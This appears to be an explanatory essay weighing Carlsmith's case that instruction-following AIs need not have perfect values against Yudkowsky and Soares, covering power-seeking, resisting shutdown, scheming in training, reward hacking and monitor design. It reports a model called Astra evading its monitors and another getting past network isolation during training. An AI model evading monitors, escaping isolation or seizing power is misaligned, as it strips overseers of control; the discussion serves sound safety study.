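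Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training. They argue that a superintelligence that pursued such drives would take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that this would happen if an AI optimized extremely hard for long-term goals that were even slightly wrong. But he argues that developers need only an AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than one whose goals they would be happy to see it pursue without limit.

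Carlsmith thinks such an AI should judge its actions rather than their distant results. It would reject any action that didn't follow its instructions, but it would not try to maximize how many instructions it follows over its lifetime. He compares it to a person who refuses to lie now even if refusing will predictably lead to five lies later.

An AI that uses a concept in this way may tolerate errors in it. Judging whether an unusual photograph shows a cat requires a less accurate idea of cats than producing the most catlike image possible. Some pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool today's image classifiers, yet the classifiers may still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI may behave oddly in some situations, but it won't necessarily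 make a catastrophic bid for power in one it actually meets. People also differ slightly in what they count as honest, and we can still trust many of them.

Safety depends on how the AI acts on dangerous inputs, which are those that give it an opportunity to go rogue. Developers can make these inputs rarer by restricting what the AI can do, so they can rely on its circumstances as well as its motives. Carlsmith says the AI has to act safely at the level of capability it has and in the setting where people use it, not at every level of capability and on every possible input.

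Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting more is not enough to make an AI rebel. The AI also weighs its prospects in a rebellion against what it can get by behaving, its aversion to the steps involved, and what it would lose if it failed. A slight desire for power would lead it to rebel only if taking over had almost no downside, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume this. The assumption is much more plausible for a superintelligence than for the intermediate systems Carlsmith has in mind, which he hopes will help researchers make stronger ones safe.

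They also object that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because greater intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could raise an AI's capability only where it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with more. This resembles Yudkowsky's own proposal that an AI pause after each gain in capability until people approve. Whether Carlsmith's approach is practical depends on how well developers can recognize an opportunity to go rogue, particularly one that only the improved AI would notice.

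### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith admits that his argument leaves several problems open, and the nearest unblocked strategy is among the largest. Customers will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as earning money over ten years. An AI that refuses to lie may still find a profitable but harmful plan that involves no lying by its own definition. The goal therefore steers the AI toward cases where its version of honesty, "schmonesty", differs from real honesty.

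The earlier grader, which one plan in a million could fool, had a 1% chance of failing in a search of 10,000 plans and was almost certain to fail in a search of 10 million. An AI's scruples also become more likely to fail if a long-term goal keeps leading it to consider dangerous actions. Carlsmith's comparison with sorting photographs fits an AI that considers such actions only occasionally, with nothing searching for the errors in its scruples, while the comparison with making the most catlike image fits an AI whose goal drives a large search.

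It is also difficult to balance how strong the AI's scruples should be, as with the reward for shutdown discussed earlier. If they are too weak, a sufficiently attractive opportunity will outweigh them. Carlsmith doesn't recommend making them absolute, because an AI that can't accept even a tiny risk of breaking a rule would be of little use. A concept could also stop applying as intended when the AI starts to understand the world differently.

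An AI might also behave well in training only to gain an opportunity later. Carlsmith is very worried about this, and says strange motives make it harder to predict how any AI will behave in new situations. Yudkowsky went further in 2022, distinguishing an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection from a corrigible one, which has other goals but still lets people correct it. He thought neither approach could succeed, for different reasons, and that the corrigible AI would have to refrain from taking over even though almost any goal gives it a reason to do so.

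Carlsmith thinks the situation is extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work. He wants developers to use these AIs at an intermediate level of capability, and to move as soon as possible to methods that let them understand and control an AI's motivations.

Carlsmith's argument refutes the claim that every powerful AI needs perfect values. The non-adversarial principle doesn't require perfect values, since it allows a limited AI that never runs a harmful search. The two conflict over an AI that has a long-term goal and a separate set of scruples. If pursuing the goal keeps producing plans that the scruples must rule out, the model contains both a planner and a grader, and its safety depends on how much the planner searches. Carlsmith's case is much stronger for an AI without such a goal, such as a monitor that only has to judge the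 next action.

### Is computer security a good model?

Much of this dispute depends on whether designers should expect an opponent. Yudkowsky's comparison between AI safety and computer security implies that they should. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejected the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that security engineers deal with existing attackers, whereas a neural network has no reason to attack its own alignment unless something has already gone wrong. He would rather base expectations on how neural networks behave than on the habits of a field in which a single oversight can be fatal.

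Carlsmith's example of image classifiers gives this some support. The classifiers have exploitable flaws, but ordinary photographs seldom trigger them because nobody chose the photographs to do so. If a language model in normal use is like a classifier processing ordinary photographs, a developer who insists on removing every flaw wastes effort.

Barak draws the opposite lesson about security, although he is also fairly optimistic. AI agents increasingly take in web pages, messages and software from many parties with conflicting interests, some of whom will try to manipulate the agents. So even a model with no harmful goals needs robust compliance, his term for keeping to its specification when an adversary supplies part of its input. He says nobody knows how to achieve this yet.

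An attacker can also arise unintentionally. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way, is common in reinforcement learning. The planners discussed earlier could likewise find their graders' errors without hostile intent. The Go experiments are less direct evidence because researchers trained those attackers on purpose, but they show that a system can perform well on average and still have serious flaws.

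Despite their dispute, Pope and Yudkowsky both think that a model attacking its own safeguards is a sign that its developers have already made a mistake. Yudkowsky tells designers not to build such a model, while Pope expects ordinary training to avoid producing one in most cases. OpenAI's tests partly support Pope, since Astra evaded its monitors mostly when researchers told it to. But the model that got past its network isolation on 20 September did so during a training run, not in a test of that isolation.
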